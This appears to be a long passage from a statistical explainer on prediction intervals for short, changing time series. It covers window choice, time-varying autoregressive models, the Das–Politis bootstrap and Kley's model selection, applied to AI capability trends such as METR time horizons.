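Weighting the windows equally is a sensible default. *Combining Forecasts under Structural Breaks Using Graphical LASSO* (Lee and Seregina, 2023) notes that equal-weighted averages of economic forecasts are hard to beat, partly because forecasters share information and make the same mistakes. Estimating better weights also adds error. Forecasts from different windows have even more in common, since they all use the latest points. If the last value is too low by chance, every window's forecast is too low, and averaging does not cancel the error.

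### Four windows compared

The next table shows the 90% intervals for quarter 16 of the invented series, computed using four windows. The underlying trend would reach 10.4 if the recent pace continued and 8.8 if the old pace returned.

| Points in window | Centre | Half-width | Interval | In hours | Contains 10.4? | Contains 8.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.8 | 1.6 | 8.17 to 11.47 | 5 to 47 | Yes | Yes |
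| 6 | 10.4 | 1.1 | 9.33 to 11.47 | 11 to 47 | Yes | No |
| 8 | 10.2 | 0.7 | 9.49 to 10.92 | 12 to 32 | Yes | No |
| 12 | 9.2 | 1.1 | 8.18 to 10.30 | 5 to 21 | No | Yes |

The six-point window contains exactly the quarters after the change, and its interval is centred on the recent pace. If that pace continues, this interval is better than the one from a single line through all twelve points, which would be too low. But if the old pace returned right after quarter 12, values would scatter around 8.8 with a standard deviation of about 0.22, and about 99% of them would fall below the six-point interval. Shortening the window moved the centre from 9.2 to 10.4 but left the half-width at 1.1 doublings, and the formula still assumes that the slope won't change again before the target date.

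The eight-point window gives the narrowest interval, even though it includes points from before and after the break. It has more points than the six-point window, and the value in quarter 5 happens to be 0.2 below the old trend, almost exactly on the fitted line. The residuals therefore show little sign that the pace changed, so a narrow interval is not evidence that all the points in its window follow one trend.

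The four-point interval contains both 8.8 and 10.4 only because four points leave the slope so uncertain. Its width is also unreliable. In nine cases out of ten, the scatter estimated from four points will be between 0.23 and 1.73 times the true value, compared with 0.63 to 1.35 times for twelve points. The t multiplier corrects for this on average if the forecaster chose the window in advance. It does not correct for trying several windows and keeping the narrowest interval, which tends to select a window where the scatter looks small by chance.

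Choosing the window by how well it fits or predicts the data causes a similar problem. The centres in the table range from 10 to 22.5 hours, and slightly different measurement errors could have led the forecaster to choose another window. Each interval is calculated as if its window had been the only candidate, so none includes the error from choosing between them. Fixing a rule in advance, such as averaging over all windows of at least four points, removes the temptation to pick a convenient result. But the interval around that average still needs to allow for the bias from old points and the errors that the windows share.

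## Fitting a time-varying autoregressive model and computing its interval

The intervals from short windows assume that each value scatters around the trend independently of its neighbours. Locally stationary methods instead estimate how strongly each value depends on earlier ones, and they let the trend, the size of the scatter or the dependence change slowly. Das and Politis used a model of this kind to construct a prediction interval.

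### Local stationarity and rescaled time

The simplest time-varying autoregressive model predicts each value from the one before it. Kley, Preuß and Fryzlewicz (2019), in *Predictive, finite-sample model choice for time series under stationarity and non-stationarity*, write it as

X(t) = a(t/T) × X(t − 1) + Z(t).

T is the number of observations and Z(t) is a random shock. The model has a mean of zero, so in a series with a trend, X(t) is the distance from the trend. The coefficient a lies between −1 and 1, so the effect of every shock fades. If a were 1, the model would be a random walk.

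The coefficient depends on rescaled time, t/T, which runs from 0 to 1 however long the series is. Suppose the coefficient rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.8. Halfway through the series it is 0.5, whether there are 12 observations or 1,200. But it changes by 0.05 from one observation to the next in the short series and by only 0.0005 in the long one.

Dahlhaus (2011), in *Locally Stationary Processes*, explains why statisticians use rescaled time. They normally judge a method by how it performs as a series gets longer. This is of little use for a changing series, because later observations may contain no information about how the series behaves today. A coefficient formula such as b + ct + dt² may also stay between −1 and 1 during the observed period and then grow without limit. In rescaled time, more data means more observations within the same span, as if a forecaster had replaced quarterly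 measurements with weekly ones. Dahlhaus acknowledges that real series do not grow in this way.

The definition of local stationarity compares the series with a stationary one. If we pick a point u in rescaled time and freeze the coefficient at a(u), the model produces a stationary series. Given the same shocks, the distance between the two series at time t is of the order of

|t/T − u| + 1/T.

The two series are therefore almost the same near u if T is large. *Prediction of Weakly Locally Stationary Processes by Auto-Regression* (Roueff and Sánchez-Pérez, 2016) restates a more general definition that Dahlhaus gave in 1997. This definition treats a series as a sum of waves of different frequencies with random heights. A smooth function A(u, λ) describes how strongly frequency λ contributes at rescaled time u. The series is locally stationary if the actual contributions at time t differ from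 A(t/T, λ) by at most K/T, for some constant K.

The coefficients must be restricted in some way because a forecaster sees only one history. If every period could have its own unrelated coefficients, there would be more unknowns than equations, as Ding and Zhou (2021) point out in *Auto-Regressive Approximations to Non-stationary Time Series, with Inference and Applications*. If the coefficients change smoothly, data from neighbouring periods can help estimate the coefficients for each period.

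In rescaled time, the next observation falls at (T + 1)/T, just outside the span of the data. With 12 observations, it lies 8% of the span beyond the last one, and with 1,200, 0.08%. As T grows, the next observation moves closer to the last, so any change between them shrinks to zero. To make forecasting feasible, Ding and Zhou (2019) assume in *Globally Optimal And Adaptive Short-Term Forecast of Locally Stationary Time Series* that the same smooth process continues to the next observation. Dahlhaus keeps the coefficients constant after the end of the data.

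The theory therefore assumes no substantial change after the last observation. A forecaster who predicts one year ahead from three years of data extrapolates by a third of the observed span, and measuring weekly instead of quarterly would not reduce that fraction.

### Estimating the coefficient from the last N points

A forecast requires the value of the coefficient at the end of the series, a(1). The usual estimate, called the local Yule-Walker estimate, uses only the last N observations. For the model above, it is

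(sum of X(t) × X(t − 1) over the last N − 1 pairs) ÷ (sum of X(t)² over the last N values).

If deviations tend to have the same sign as the ones before them, most of the products are positive and so is the estimate.

If X(t) is the distance of the invented series from the single fitted line, the estimate is 0.41 with all twelve quarters and 0.26 with the last six. This apparent moderate dependence comes from the change of slope, which leaves several neighbouring points on the same side of the line. With distances measured from the underlying trend instead, the estimate from all twelve quarters is −0.41. The standard error for twelve independent values would be about 0.29, so neither 0.41 nor −0.41 is strong evidence of dependence.

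Choosing N involves the same trade-off as choosing the window for a trend line. Dahlhaus calculates that, for a segment centred on the time of interest, the bias grows with the square of the segment's length and the variance is inversely proportional to the length. The best length is then proportional to T^(4/5).

At the end of a series, all the data lie on one side, so the estimate lags behind a changing coefficient. Kley and colleagues give a best segment length proportional to T^(2/3) for this case. If the constant of proportionality were 1, the best segment for a series of 1,000 observations would be 100 observations long instead of about 250. They warn that the rule offers little practical guidance because the constant depends on how the true process changes.

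To forecast several periods ahead, Kley and colleagues apply the estimated coefficients repeatedly. The last value of the invented series is 0.16 doublings above the single line. With a coefficient of 0.41, we would expect the next value to be 0.07 above the line and the value a year ahead to be less than 0.005 above it. The autoregression can therefore improve a forecast for next quarter, but a forecast for next year depends almost entirely on the trend. The dependence between quarters also has little effect on the width of a one-year interval. Shocks accumulate, but each fades quickly, so the scatter around the line is only 10% larger after four quarters than after one, and hardly grows after that.

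### The end of the series

The trend is also hardest to estimate at the end of the series, where the forecaster needs it. In the middle, a smoothing method can average values from both sides. If the trend rises in a roughly straight line, the earlier values are too low by about as much as the later ones are too high, and the errors cancel out. At the end there are no later values, so the average lags behind the trend.

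In the invented series, the average of the last four values is 6.0. If the recent pace continued, the underlying trend would reach 8.0 in quarter 13. A line through the same four values gives a much better forecast, 7.75. With equally weighted points, this forecast has a simple form:

last value + 0.5 × (second-last value − fourth-last value).

The fourth-last value gets a weight of −0.5. This negative weight lets the line continue the trend instead of lagging behind it, but also makes the forecast noisier. If the scatter is independent, the variance of the forecast is 1.5 times that of a single value, compared with 0.25 times for the average.

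Dahlhaus uses 128 artificial observations to show how poor estimates can be at the edges of the data. The observations come from an autoregressive model with two coefficients, one of which changes over time. A polynomial follows the changing coefficient remarkably well for such a small sample, except in roughly the first and last 6% of the span, and a forecast would rely on the last 6%. Ding and Zhou similarly note that methods that weight nearby data most heavily give more volatile estimates near the end, because fewer observations are close by.

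### The interval of Das and Politis, step by step

Das and Politis start from the model

Y(t) = μ(t) + σ(t) × W(t).

Here μ(t) is the trend, σ(t) is the size of the scatter around it, and W(t) is a stationary series with mean 0 and variance 1. The trend and the scatter may change slowly, but the dependence between neighbouring values of W stays the same, so the autoregression in this version has constant coefficients.

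The procedure for a 90% interval has eight steps:

1. Smooth the series, using only values up to each date, to estimate μ. Smooth the squared values in the same way, subtract μ² and take the square root to estimate σ.
2. Choose the bandwidth of the smoother by testing several. For each one, predict every value from the values before it, and keep the bandwidth with the smallest squared errors.
3. Subtract μ from each value and divide by σ to get the residuals, which are estimates of W.
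4. Fit an autoregressive model to the residuals. Akaike's information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra coefficients, decides how many earlier values to include. The part of each residual that the model fails to predict is a shock.
5. Forecast the next residual, multiply it by σ and add μ. The result is the central forecast.
6. Draw shocks at random from the estimated ones, with replacement, and run the model forwards to create an artificial series as long as the real one. Estimate μ, σ and the autoregression again from this artificial series, and use these new estimates to forecast the next value.
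7. Create an artificial next value from the original estimates and one more random shock. Subtract the forecast from step 6 to get one artificial forecast error.
8. Repeat steps 6 and 7 many times. Add the 5th and 95th percentiles of the artificial errors to the central forecast.

Both the forecast in step 6 and the artificial value in step 7 use the last residuals of the real series, so the interval describes what may follow from the series' current position. Each repetition re-estimates the trend, the scatter and the autoregression, so the interval includes uncertainty in all three as well as in the next shock. It does not account for error from choosing one bandwidth, which stays fixed across repetitions, or for a break after the last value.

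Das and Politis add a correction for intervals that are too narrow or too wide. They run a second bootstrap inside the first and look for a bandwidth in the inner one that brings coverage to 90%. With 250 repetitions at each level, each bandwidth they try requires 62,500 fits.

We can follow the main steps by hand for the invented series if we smooth by fitting a straight line to the last few points. The typical error in predicting quarters 7 to 12, each one quarter ahead, is 0.39 doublings with three points, 0.35 with four, 0.43 with five and 0.44 with six. We therefore choose four points in step 2, although six forecasts are weak evidence for such small differences. The central forecast for quarter 13 is 7.75, or 3.6 hours.

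### Why predictive residuals give better coverage

Step 3 can use either fitted or predictive residuals. A fitted residual is the difference between a value and a trend estimate that includes that value. A predictive residual is the difference between a value and a trend estimate based only on earlier values. Das and Politis prefer predictive residuals because the next value will also be compared with a trend estimated without it. Fitted residuals are too small because each value pulls the trend estimate towards itself.

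In a short window, fitted residuals are much smaller than predictive residuals. With a four-point window in the invented series, the typical fitted residual is 0.12 doublings and the typical predictive residual is 0.35. The points scatter around the underlying trend by about 0.22 doublings.

We can compute a rough 90% interval by replacing the bootstrap with a normal distribution and keeping the scatter constant. We leave out the autoregression because neighbouring predictive residuals are almost uncorrelated here, and we subtract the average residual, just as the bootstrap subtracts the average shock. For quarter 13, fitted residuals give an interval of 7.4 to 8.1, or 2.9 to 4.4 hours. Predictive residuals give 6.9 to 8.6, or 2.0 to 6.6 hours. If we knew the true scatter, the interval would be 7.2 to 8.3.

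If the recent pace continues, the next value will fall outside the interval built from fitted residuals about 40% of the time. It will almost always fall inside the interval built from predictive residuals, which is too wide because predictive residuals already include the error in the estimated line and the bootstrap adds that error again. In a window of 100 points, the line's error is small and the two kinds of residual are nearly equal. In a window of four points, using predictive residuals instead of fitted ones nearly triples the interval's width.

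### A version without a trend-and-scatter formula

Subtracting a trend and dividing by the size of the scatter may not make a series stationary, because the shape of the scatter can also change. For example, METR's lopsided interval for Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that errors in the newest estimates may be less symmetric than those in older ones.

Das and Politis therefore also propose a "model-free" method, which estimates the whole distribution of values around each date and replaces each value with its position in that distribution. A value higher than 84% of the local distribution becomes 0.84, which corresponds to +1 on a standard normal scale. After converting every value, the method removes the correlation between neighbours, which should leave independent, normally distributed numbers. To simulate the next value, the forecaster draws another such number and reverses the steps.

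A variant called "limit model-free" draws these numbers from a normal distribution instead of from the transformed data. According to Das and Politis, it needs the local distribution only at the date of the forecast, so it uses only the observations in the last window, and earlier outliers and breaks do not affect it.

The problem at the end of the series also arises here, because the method has to extrapolate a distribution. Negative weights help with this, but they can produce impossible results, such as a probability that falls as the range of values grows. The econometrician Bruce Hansen's correction sets the negative weights to zero, which gives up some of the ability to extrapolate. Das and Politis keep the negative weights and repair the distribution afterwards, which they call the monotone local linear method.

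### Coverage in simulations and in a climate record

Das and Politis tested the methods on artificial series of 1,000 observations with a sine-wave trend. In one test, the errors followed an autoregressive model that used the last five values. In the other, they followed a nonlinear rule that changed depending on whether the last error was above or below a threshold. Each coverage figure comes from 250 such series.

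They also used the stalagmite record from Oman. Its 1,345 samples cover about 10,300 years, and the ratio of two oxygen isotopes in each sample indicates how strong the monsoon was. They predicted each of the last 62 values, using the 189 values before it to choose the bandwidth.

The table shows the coverage of nominal 90% intervals, followed by their average width. The first pair of figures is for predictive residuals, and the pair in brackets is for fitted residuals.

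| Method | Autoregressive errors | Nonlinear errors | Stalagmite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based, local average | 88%, 0.70 (83%, 0.56) | 86%, 3.27 (81%, 2.84) | 82%, 0.78 (78%, 0.55) |
| Model-based, local line | 92%, 0.78 (88%, 0.70) | 85%, 3.12 (81%, 2.78) | 87%, 0.87 (84%, 0.73) |
| Model-free, local average | 85%, 0.74 (83%, 0.64) | 88%, 4.00 (90%, 2.95) | 94%, 0.80 (84%, 0.51) |
| Model-free, Hansen's correction | 88%, 0.75 (84%, 0.65) | 88%, 4.05 (84%, 2.73) | 87%, 0.73 (84%, 0.59) |
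| Model-free, monotone | 89%, 0.73 (88%, 0.64) | 89%, 3.89 (86%, 2.66) | 90%, 0.72 (89%, 0.58) |
| Limit model-free, local average | 86%, 0.74 (83%, 0.64) | 87%, 3.99 (88%, 2.94) | 95%, 0.79 (84%, 0.50) |
| Limit model-free, Hansen's correction | 88%, 0.76 (85%, 0.65) | 88%, 4.04 (84%, 2.72) | 89%, 0.73 (81%, 0.56) |
| Limit model-free, monotone | 89%, 0.74 (88%, 0.65) | 88%, 3.95 (84%, 2.66) | 90%, 0.74 (89%, 0.61) |

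Six more versions, which estimate the correlation between neighbours in another way, had coverage between 85% and 91% with predictive residuals.

Predictive residuals improved coverage in every case except the model-free local averages with nonlinear errors. Most of the remaining differences between methods are too small to interpret. With 250 series, a coverage figure has a standard error of about two percentage points, so 88% and 90% are practically the same.

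The monotone method was the most consistent, with coverage of 89% or 90% in all three tests when it used predictive residuals. Its advantage over the model-based local line is clearest in the stalagmite data, where its intervals were 17% narrower and contained slightly more of the outcomes. With nonlinear errors, its coverage was higher partly because its intervals were 25% wider.

Good coverage required wide intervals, even with 1,000 observations. Someone who knew the exact process behind the autoregressive errors could have achieved 90% coverage with intervals 0.46 wide. The estimated intervals that used predictive residuals were 1.5 to 1.7 times as wide. The trend in both simulations also changed very slowly. With autoregressive errors, it moved by at most 0.006 from one value to the next, while the shocks had a standard deviation of 0.14. With nonlinear errors, the corresponding figures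 were 0.03 and 0.4. In the invented series, by contrast, the slope doubled within a quarter.

The stalagmite test is a weaker check than the simulations. Its 90% coverage means that 56 of 62 outcomes fell inside their intervals, and the standard error is about four percentage points. Das and Politis also picked a stretch of the record that appears to have a linear trend, so the test does not show how the intervals would perform just after a change of pace. On that stretch, the central forecasts of the best model-free method had a squared error 12% lower than those of RAMPFIT, a climate program that fits a level, a ramp and another level. RAMPFIT was not designed to produce prediction intervals.

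### Other locally stationary forecasts

Other researchers have concentrated on the central forecast. The table compares what they predict and what they assume.

| Work | What may change over time | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Das and Politis | Trend and scatter, or the whole local distribution | The next value, with an interval |
| Roueff and Sánchez-Pérez | Scatter and dependence, around a mean of zero | The next value, from a fixed number of recent ones |
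| Dette and Wu | A very smooth trend, scatter and dependence | The next value, from all earlier ones |
| Ding and Zhou | Smooth trend, scatter and dependence | The next value or one a few steps ahead, with an estimate of the squared error |

Roueff and Sánchez-Pérez use a local Yule-Walker estimate that can give less weight to values at the edges of the segment. They prove that when the coefficients change with limited smoothness, the estimate's error shrinks as fast as any method can achieve, and they add a correction that extends this result to smoother changes. The series must have a mean of zero, so a forecaster would first have to subtract an estimated trend from the AI data, and the proof does not cover the error from that step.

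Dette and Wu (2020), in *Prediction in locally stationary time series*, include the trend in their theory and do not use an autoregressive model. They estimate how neighbouring values vary together at each point in time, treat distant values as uncorrelated, and calculate the best weights for all earlier values, so the forecaster does not have to choose how many recent values to include.

That decision matters in short series. Dette and Wu simulated a process in which each error depended on the previous six, and where the lowest possible squared forecast error was 1. Their own method's squared error was 1.28 with 250 observations and 1.08 with 1,000. With 250 observations, the method of Roueff and Sánchez-Pérez had a squared error of 1.34 when it used three earlier values and 32 when it used nine, because the matrix of estimated correlations sometimes could not be inverted.

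Dette and Wu also prove that, if the errors follow a time-varying autoregressive model, the distribution of the forecast error approaches that of the next shock as the series grows and the estimation error disappears. A forecaster could turn this into a 90% interval by adding the 5th and 95th percentiles of the shocks to the forecast, but the interval would leave out the estimation error that remains in a shorter series. If the errors are normal, a squared error of 1.28 would reduce the interval's coverage to about 85%. The bootstrap of Das and Politis is meant to include the estimation error.

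Ding and Zhou use the whole series instead of a window. They describe each changing coefficient as a weighted sum of a few fixed curves, such as polynomials, and estimate all the weights in one ordinary regression. This makes better use of old data if the coefficients change smoothly, but it requires estimating many weights. Using three curves each for the trend term and one autoregressive coefficient gives six weights, and the twelve quarters of the invented series provide only eleven equations for estimating them.

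### Kinks, jumps and longer lead times

Das and Politis state that their methods remain valid if the trend is continuous and only piecewise smooth, so a sudden steepening in an AI trend does not by itself rule them out. The underlying trend of the invented series meets this condition because it bends after quarter 6 without jumping. A trend with a sudden rise in level, like the one dprkay found at the release of Mythos, does not meet it. Dette and Wu require a trend whose curvature changes gradually, which excludes both jumps and kinks.

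A kink harms the fit less than a jump because values just before a kink are still close to the new trend line. When the slope rises by 0.4 doublings a quarter, a value from one quarter before the change is 0.4 doublings from the new line. With monthly data, the closest earlier value would be only 0.13 doublings away. After a jump of one doubling, the last value before the jump is a full doubling too low, however often the forecaster measures.

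This argument relies on many observations close to the kink. With quarterly data, the kink in the invented series still distorts several forecasts. The line through quarters 4 to 7 predicts 3.5 for quarter 8, which is 0.7 too low, and the change of slope accounts for 0.4 of that error. The bootstrap would treat the whole 0.7 as an ordinary shock that could recur in any quarter, in either direction, so an old change of pace widens the interval without making it steeper.

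*Empirical spectral processes for locally stationary time series* (2009) uses a looser definition of local stationarity that allows the parameters to jump, provided that their total variation is finite. A forecast still needs enough data from after the last jump. The limit model-free method uses only the data in its final window, but it requires those values to be approximately stationary. At 0.8 doublings a quarter, four consecutive quarterly values of an AI trend span 2.4 doublings, so the forecaster would have to remove the trend first.

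Das and Politis give prediction intervals for only one step ahead. Ding and Zhou forecast a fixed number of steps ahead, but any fixed number of steps covers a smaller and smaller share of the rescaled time span as the sample grows. Neither result supports extending a local trend a year beyond three years of data.

A forecaster could still extend the line through the last four points, which reaches 9.8 in quarter 16 of the invented series. An autoregressive coefficient of 0.41 would change that value by less than 0.01. Unless the model also lets the slope wander, its forecast is therefore practically the same as the one from an ordinary four-point window, whose 90% interval ran from 5 to 47 hours. Using yearly values would turn a one-year forecast into a single step but leave only three observations to fit.

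## Checking the model's assumptions against a few dozen points

Das and Politis tested their intervals on simulated series of 1,000 observations, whereas the METR data that Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed cover 26 AI models. With so few points, a time-varying model that describes the process correctly can still forecast worse than a simpler, incorrect one, because the error from estimating its extra coefficients can outweigh the benefit of a better description.

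### When the wrong model forecasts better

Kley and colleagues demonstrate this with an artificial series in which each value depends on the two before it. Over the series, the coefficient on the most recent value rises from 0.15 to 0.30, and the coefficient on the value before that falls from 0.25 to 0.10. They predict a value nine-tenths of the way through, using stationary models fitted to all earlier data and time-varying models fitted to a recent window.

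With 50 observations, a stationary model that used only one earlier value forecast best, although the true process uses two and changes over time. With 500 observations, a stationary model with two earlier values did better. The time-varying model was visibly better only with 5,000 observations and a well-chosen window.

Perfect knowledge of the dependence would also make a prediction interval only 6% narrower, because the series has a variance of about 1.13 and a forecast using the true coefficients would have a mean squared error of 1.00.

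A test for stationarity isn't enough to choose a model. Kley and colleagues point out that a series may be long enough for a test to detect a change but too short for a time-varying model to forecast better than a stationary one.

### Choosing a model by its forecasts

Kley and colleagues therefore compare models by their past forecasts. They set aside two blocks of equal length at the end of the series. On the first block, they compare stationary models that use different numbers of earlier values and pick the best one. They do the same for time-varying models, which also differ in window length. They then compare the two winners on the second block and use the time-varying model if

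squared error of stationary model ÷ squared error of time-varying model ≥ 1 + δ.

The forecaster chooses δ, the improvement that would justify a more complex model. If δ is 0.1, the stationary model's squared error has to be at least 10% larger than the time-varying model's. The second block is necessary because there are many more time-varying candidates than stationary ones, so the best time-varying one is more likely to have done well on the first block by luck.

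They prove that, under certain conditions, the kind of model that wins on the second block will almost certainly win on the next block too if the series is long enough. They also simulated 15 processes, 12 of which changed over time, with 100 to 10,000 observations. In one process, the coefficient moved between 0.61 and 0.99. With 100 observations, each block had 12 values, and the one-step winner on the second block also won on the next block in only 53% of simulations, little better than chance. This rose to 64% with 1,000 observations and 99% with 10,000.

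For this process, the stationary model had the lower average error at 100 observations, but from 500 observations on, the time-varying model gave better forecasts of the final block. In another process, the coefficient changed by the same amount but stayed between 0.11 and 0.49. There, the stationary model was better up to 1,000 observations, and the time-varying model's later advantage was tiny.

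Kley and colleagues conclude that a time-varying model forecasts better only if the series is long, the coefficients change a lot, or the coefficient is close to 1, which means shocks fade slowly. Otherwise, a forecaster can use the stationary model without losing much accuracy.

For a series of 26 values, the formula used to set the block length gives blocks of three. Three forecast errors are too few to identify the better model reliably unless the difference between the models is very large.

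The invented series has such a difference, but in its slope. Suppose we use quarters 7 to 9 as the first block and quarters 10 to 12 as the second, and forecast one quarter ahead with straight lines. Among windows of three to six points, the three-point window has the smallest errors on the first block. On the second block, a line through all earlier quarters has about three times the squared error of the three-point line. Kley and colleagues study series with a mean of zero, in which only the scatter and the dependence can change, so their results are evidence against estimating time-varying autoregressive coefficients from a short AI series, but not against using a local slope.

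### House prices, temperatures and share prices

Kley and colleagues also tried the procedure on three real series. The first consists of 263 monthly percentage changes in London house prices. They used 2014 as the first block and 2015 as the second, then forecast 2016. The table gives the stationary model's squared error divided by that of the time-varying model, so a value above 1 means the time-varying model had the smaller error.

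| Months ahead | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1.02 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| 6 | 1.23 | 1.01 |

With δ = 0, a forecaster would have used the time-varying model for lead times of three to six months. At three and four months, that model's squared errors in 2016 were 24% and 35% larger than the stationary model's. With δ = 0.05, the forecaster would have avoided both mistakes. At five and six months, the time-varying model's advantage fell from more than 20% in 2015 to about 1% in 2016.

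The second series contains 11,680 daily temperatures from Hohenpeißenberg in Germany, with the trend and seasonal variation removed. The squared errors of the two kinds of model differed by less than 2% in every comparison. Kley and colleagues suggest that the dependence between days may have changed less than the average temperature did.

The time-varying model was clearly more accurate on the third series, which measures the daily volatility of the FTSE 100 share index from January 2015 to May 2017. Forecasts became worse when the window reached back past the British referendum on EU membership in June 2016, and the best windows were only 53 to 79 days long. On the final 20 days, the stationary model's typical error was 1.2 to 1.8 times as large as the time-varying model's. By then, 234 daily values had accumulated since the referendum. Collecting that many monthly points after a break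 in an AI trend would take almost 20 years.

### Seventeen residuals

The bootstrap of Das and Politis draws its shocks from past residuals. With n observations, a bandwidth of b and an autoregression that uses p earlier values, there are n − b − p residuals. For 26 models, a bandwidth of 8 and one earlier value, that leaves 17. With the same settings, the 11 record-setting models in METR's January 2026 estimates would leave only two.

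Each of the 17 residuals makes up 5.9% of the draws, so the 5th percentile of the shocks is the lowest residual and the 95th percentile is the highest. If shocks are independent, the next one has a 2 in 18 chance, or 11%, of falling outside the range of the previous 17. A 90% interval is about the most that 17 residuals can support. A 95% interval would require at least 39 residuals, or 48 models. The bootstrap also adds estimation error, which widens the interval, but it can't draw a shock larger than any in the data.

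Das and Politis count "a hundred or so data points" as a small sample, for which they recommend a simpler way of choosing the bandwidth. A quarterly series takes 25 years to reach that length. Classical methods also have trouble with short series. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compares forecasting methods on nine simulated processes. On average, the classical methods' 80% intervals contained less than 80% of outcomes with 24 observations, and at least 80% with 96 or more.

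The autoregressive coefficient is also very uncertain in a short window. Its standard error is roughly

√((1 − a²) ÷ N),

where a is the coefficient and N is the number of points. For a coefficient of 0.5 and ten points, this is 0.27, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 1.04. That includes both 0 (no dependence) and 1 (a random walk). Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take 75 points.

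This uncertainty affects the interval's width. Over four quarters, the accumulated shocks have 1.33 times the variance of a single shock if the coefficient is 0.5, and 4 times if it is 1. The part of the interval that comes from shocks is then 1.7 times as wide with a coefficient of 1 as with 0.5, and ten points are too few to distinguish the two cases.

### Irregular gaps between models

Das and Politis treat the stalagmite samples as evenly spaced because the gaps hardly vary in the part they forecast, and they leave uneven spacing to future work. Notable AI models may come out less regularly, with two in one month and none in the next four.

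Suppose that deviations from the trend have a correlation of 0.5 three months apart. If the correlation decays exponentially with time, it is 0.79 after one month and 0.25 after six. The last model is therefore a much better guide to a model released next month than to one released in half a year. A forecaster who numbers the models in order of release and uses a coefficient of 0.5 for every gap would make the interval 42% too wide after one month and 11% too narrow after six, leaving aside errors in the trend.

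A continuous-time autoregressive model solves this problem by making the correlation depend on the time between two releases:

correlation after d months = (correlation after 3 months)^(d/3).

It has no more coefficients than the ordinary model, but its coefficient is just as hard to estimate from ten points. The forecaster should also define the window in months and check how many AI models it contains, because a 12-month window could hold three or ten.

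### Jumps in the trend

AI capability trends don't always meet the condition that a trend may change slope but not jump to a new level. Epoch AI found that reasoning models both started from a higher level and improved faster on three of four measures.

Using a short window protects a forecast from a jump only after the jump has left the window. *SynForecast* (2026) tests this by adding a jump of three standard deviations at different dates in simulated monthly series of 144 observations. A neural network that used only the last 18 observations was almost unaffected by earlier jumps but strongly affected by jumps inside its window. Exponential smoothing fitted to the whole history lost a little accuracy when the jump was at least six months old, and it lost far less than the neural network when the jump was exactly six months old.

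A jump can also make intervals too wide by inflating the estimated scatter. *Foundation or Formula?* tests forecasts of a process with a structural break. The classical methods' 80% intervals contained 97% to almost 100% of outcomes. The intervals from TimesFM-3, a Google model trained on many other time series, were about half as wide and contained 83% to 89%.

If the date of the jump is known, the forecaster can restart the smoothing there, but this uses up more data. With 13 models on each side, a bandwidth of 8 and one earlier value, each side has four residuals, for a total of eight instead of the 17 available without a restart. A bandwidth of 4 would give each side eight residuals but make the estimated trend much noisier.

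### Measurement errors

Like a random walk, an ordinary autoregressive model carries measurement errors into its forecasts. Independent measurement errors also make real dependence look weaker. If the true deviations have a coefficient of 0.5 and measurement noise makes up half of the observed variance, the correlation between neighbouring observations is only 0.25.

Shared errors have the opposite effect. Nguyen and Fithian's flexible difficulty curve changed the estimates most for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some moved outside METR's 95% intervals. Models with similar horizons often have similar release dates, so an error in this range can push several neighbouring points in the same direction. An autoregression would treat this as dependence between models and carry the error forward, even after new models have horizons outside the affected range.

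A state-space model can correct for measurement errors of known size. It has one equation for true capability and another for the measurement. After each new estimate, it moves its forecast towards the measured value by the fraction

P ÷ (P + R),

where P is the variance of the forecast error and R is the variance of the measurement error. Suppose the forecast has a standard error of 0.5 doublings. METR's interval for o3 implies a measurement error of about 0.37 doublings, so the forecast would move 65% of the way to the new value. For Claude Opus 4.6, the measurement error is about 0.93 doublings if we treat the lopsided interval as symmetric, and the forecast would move only 22% of the way.

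This repair suits AI data well because the forecaster can estimate R from information METR publishes rather than from the scatter of a few points. The simple formula assumes independent errors. To account for shared errors, the forecaster also needs to know how the errors correlate between models.

### A year is many steps ahead

If 26 models span three years, forecasting a year ahead means forecasting about nine models ahead, but Das and Politis's intervals cover only the next model.

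A forecaster can apply a one-step forecasting model repeatedly, as Kley and colleagues do, or fit a separate one that predicts each value directly from the value nine AI models earlier. A series of 26 AI models provides only 17 pairs of values for fitting the separate forecasting model, and the gaps between the paired values overlap. Only two gaps of nine fit in the series without overlapping.

Repeating a one-step model uses more of the data, but the dependence it relies on soon fades. With a quarterly coefficient of 0.5, knowing today's deviation reduces the squared error a year ahead by about 0.5% of the variance of a single shock, while estimating the coefficient from ten points adds roughly 2.5% of that variance. The year-ahead forecast would therefore be slightly better without the autoregression. One quarter ahead, estimating the coefficient from ten points improves the forecast only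 if the coefficient is above 0.3 or below −0.3.

The theory also requires longer windows of data at longer lead times. The minimum window length in the proof by Kley and colleagues includes the factor h × 2^h, where h is the number of steps ahead. This factor rises from 2 for one step to 64 for four. Their simulations suggest that the procedure can work with less data than the proof requires, but the two kinds of model also tended to perform more similarly at longer lead times.

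### Borrowing data from other benchmarks

Combining several benchmarks would give the forecaster more points. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the time horizon method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use, although the data for many of those benchmarks are less robust. The method doesn't suit every area. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a low correlation between how long video understanding tasks take humans and how often AI succeeds at them.

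Four benchmarks with 26 models each provide 104 results, but they involve the same models. A model that does unusually well on one benchmark will often do well on the others. If deviations on any two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.7, the four results for each model contain as much information about their common average as

4 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.7) = 1.3

independent results. The 104 results are then worth about 34.

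Pooling is most useful for quantities that the benchmarks plausibly share, such as the autoregressive coefficient. Farmer and Lafond did this by using one value of θ for all their technologies. Pooling is less useful for learning how often trends break, because the arrival of reasoning models affected several benchmarks at once.

### Compute series and daily data

Data on computing power meet some of these assumptions better than capability scores do. The table compares how well four kinds of series suit a time-varying autoregressive model.

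| Series | Number of points | Spacing | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | A few dozen | Irregular | Large, partly shared, with published intervals |
| Training compute | Potentially many more | Irregular | Depend on what developers disclose |
| Chip sales | Four a year | Regular | Often similar from quarter to quarter |
| Daily prices or usage | Hundreds | Regular | Usually small |

Analysts can estimate training compute for models that nobody has tested on METR's tasks, so a compute series can be much longer than one based on those tasks. But if an analyst assumes the same chip efficiency for all of a company's models, the errors in their compute estimates will be correlated.

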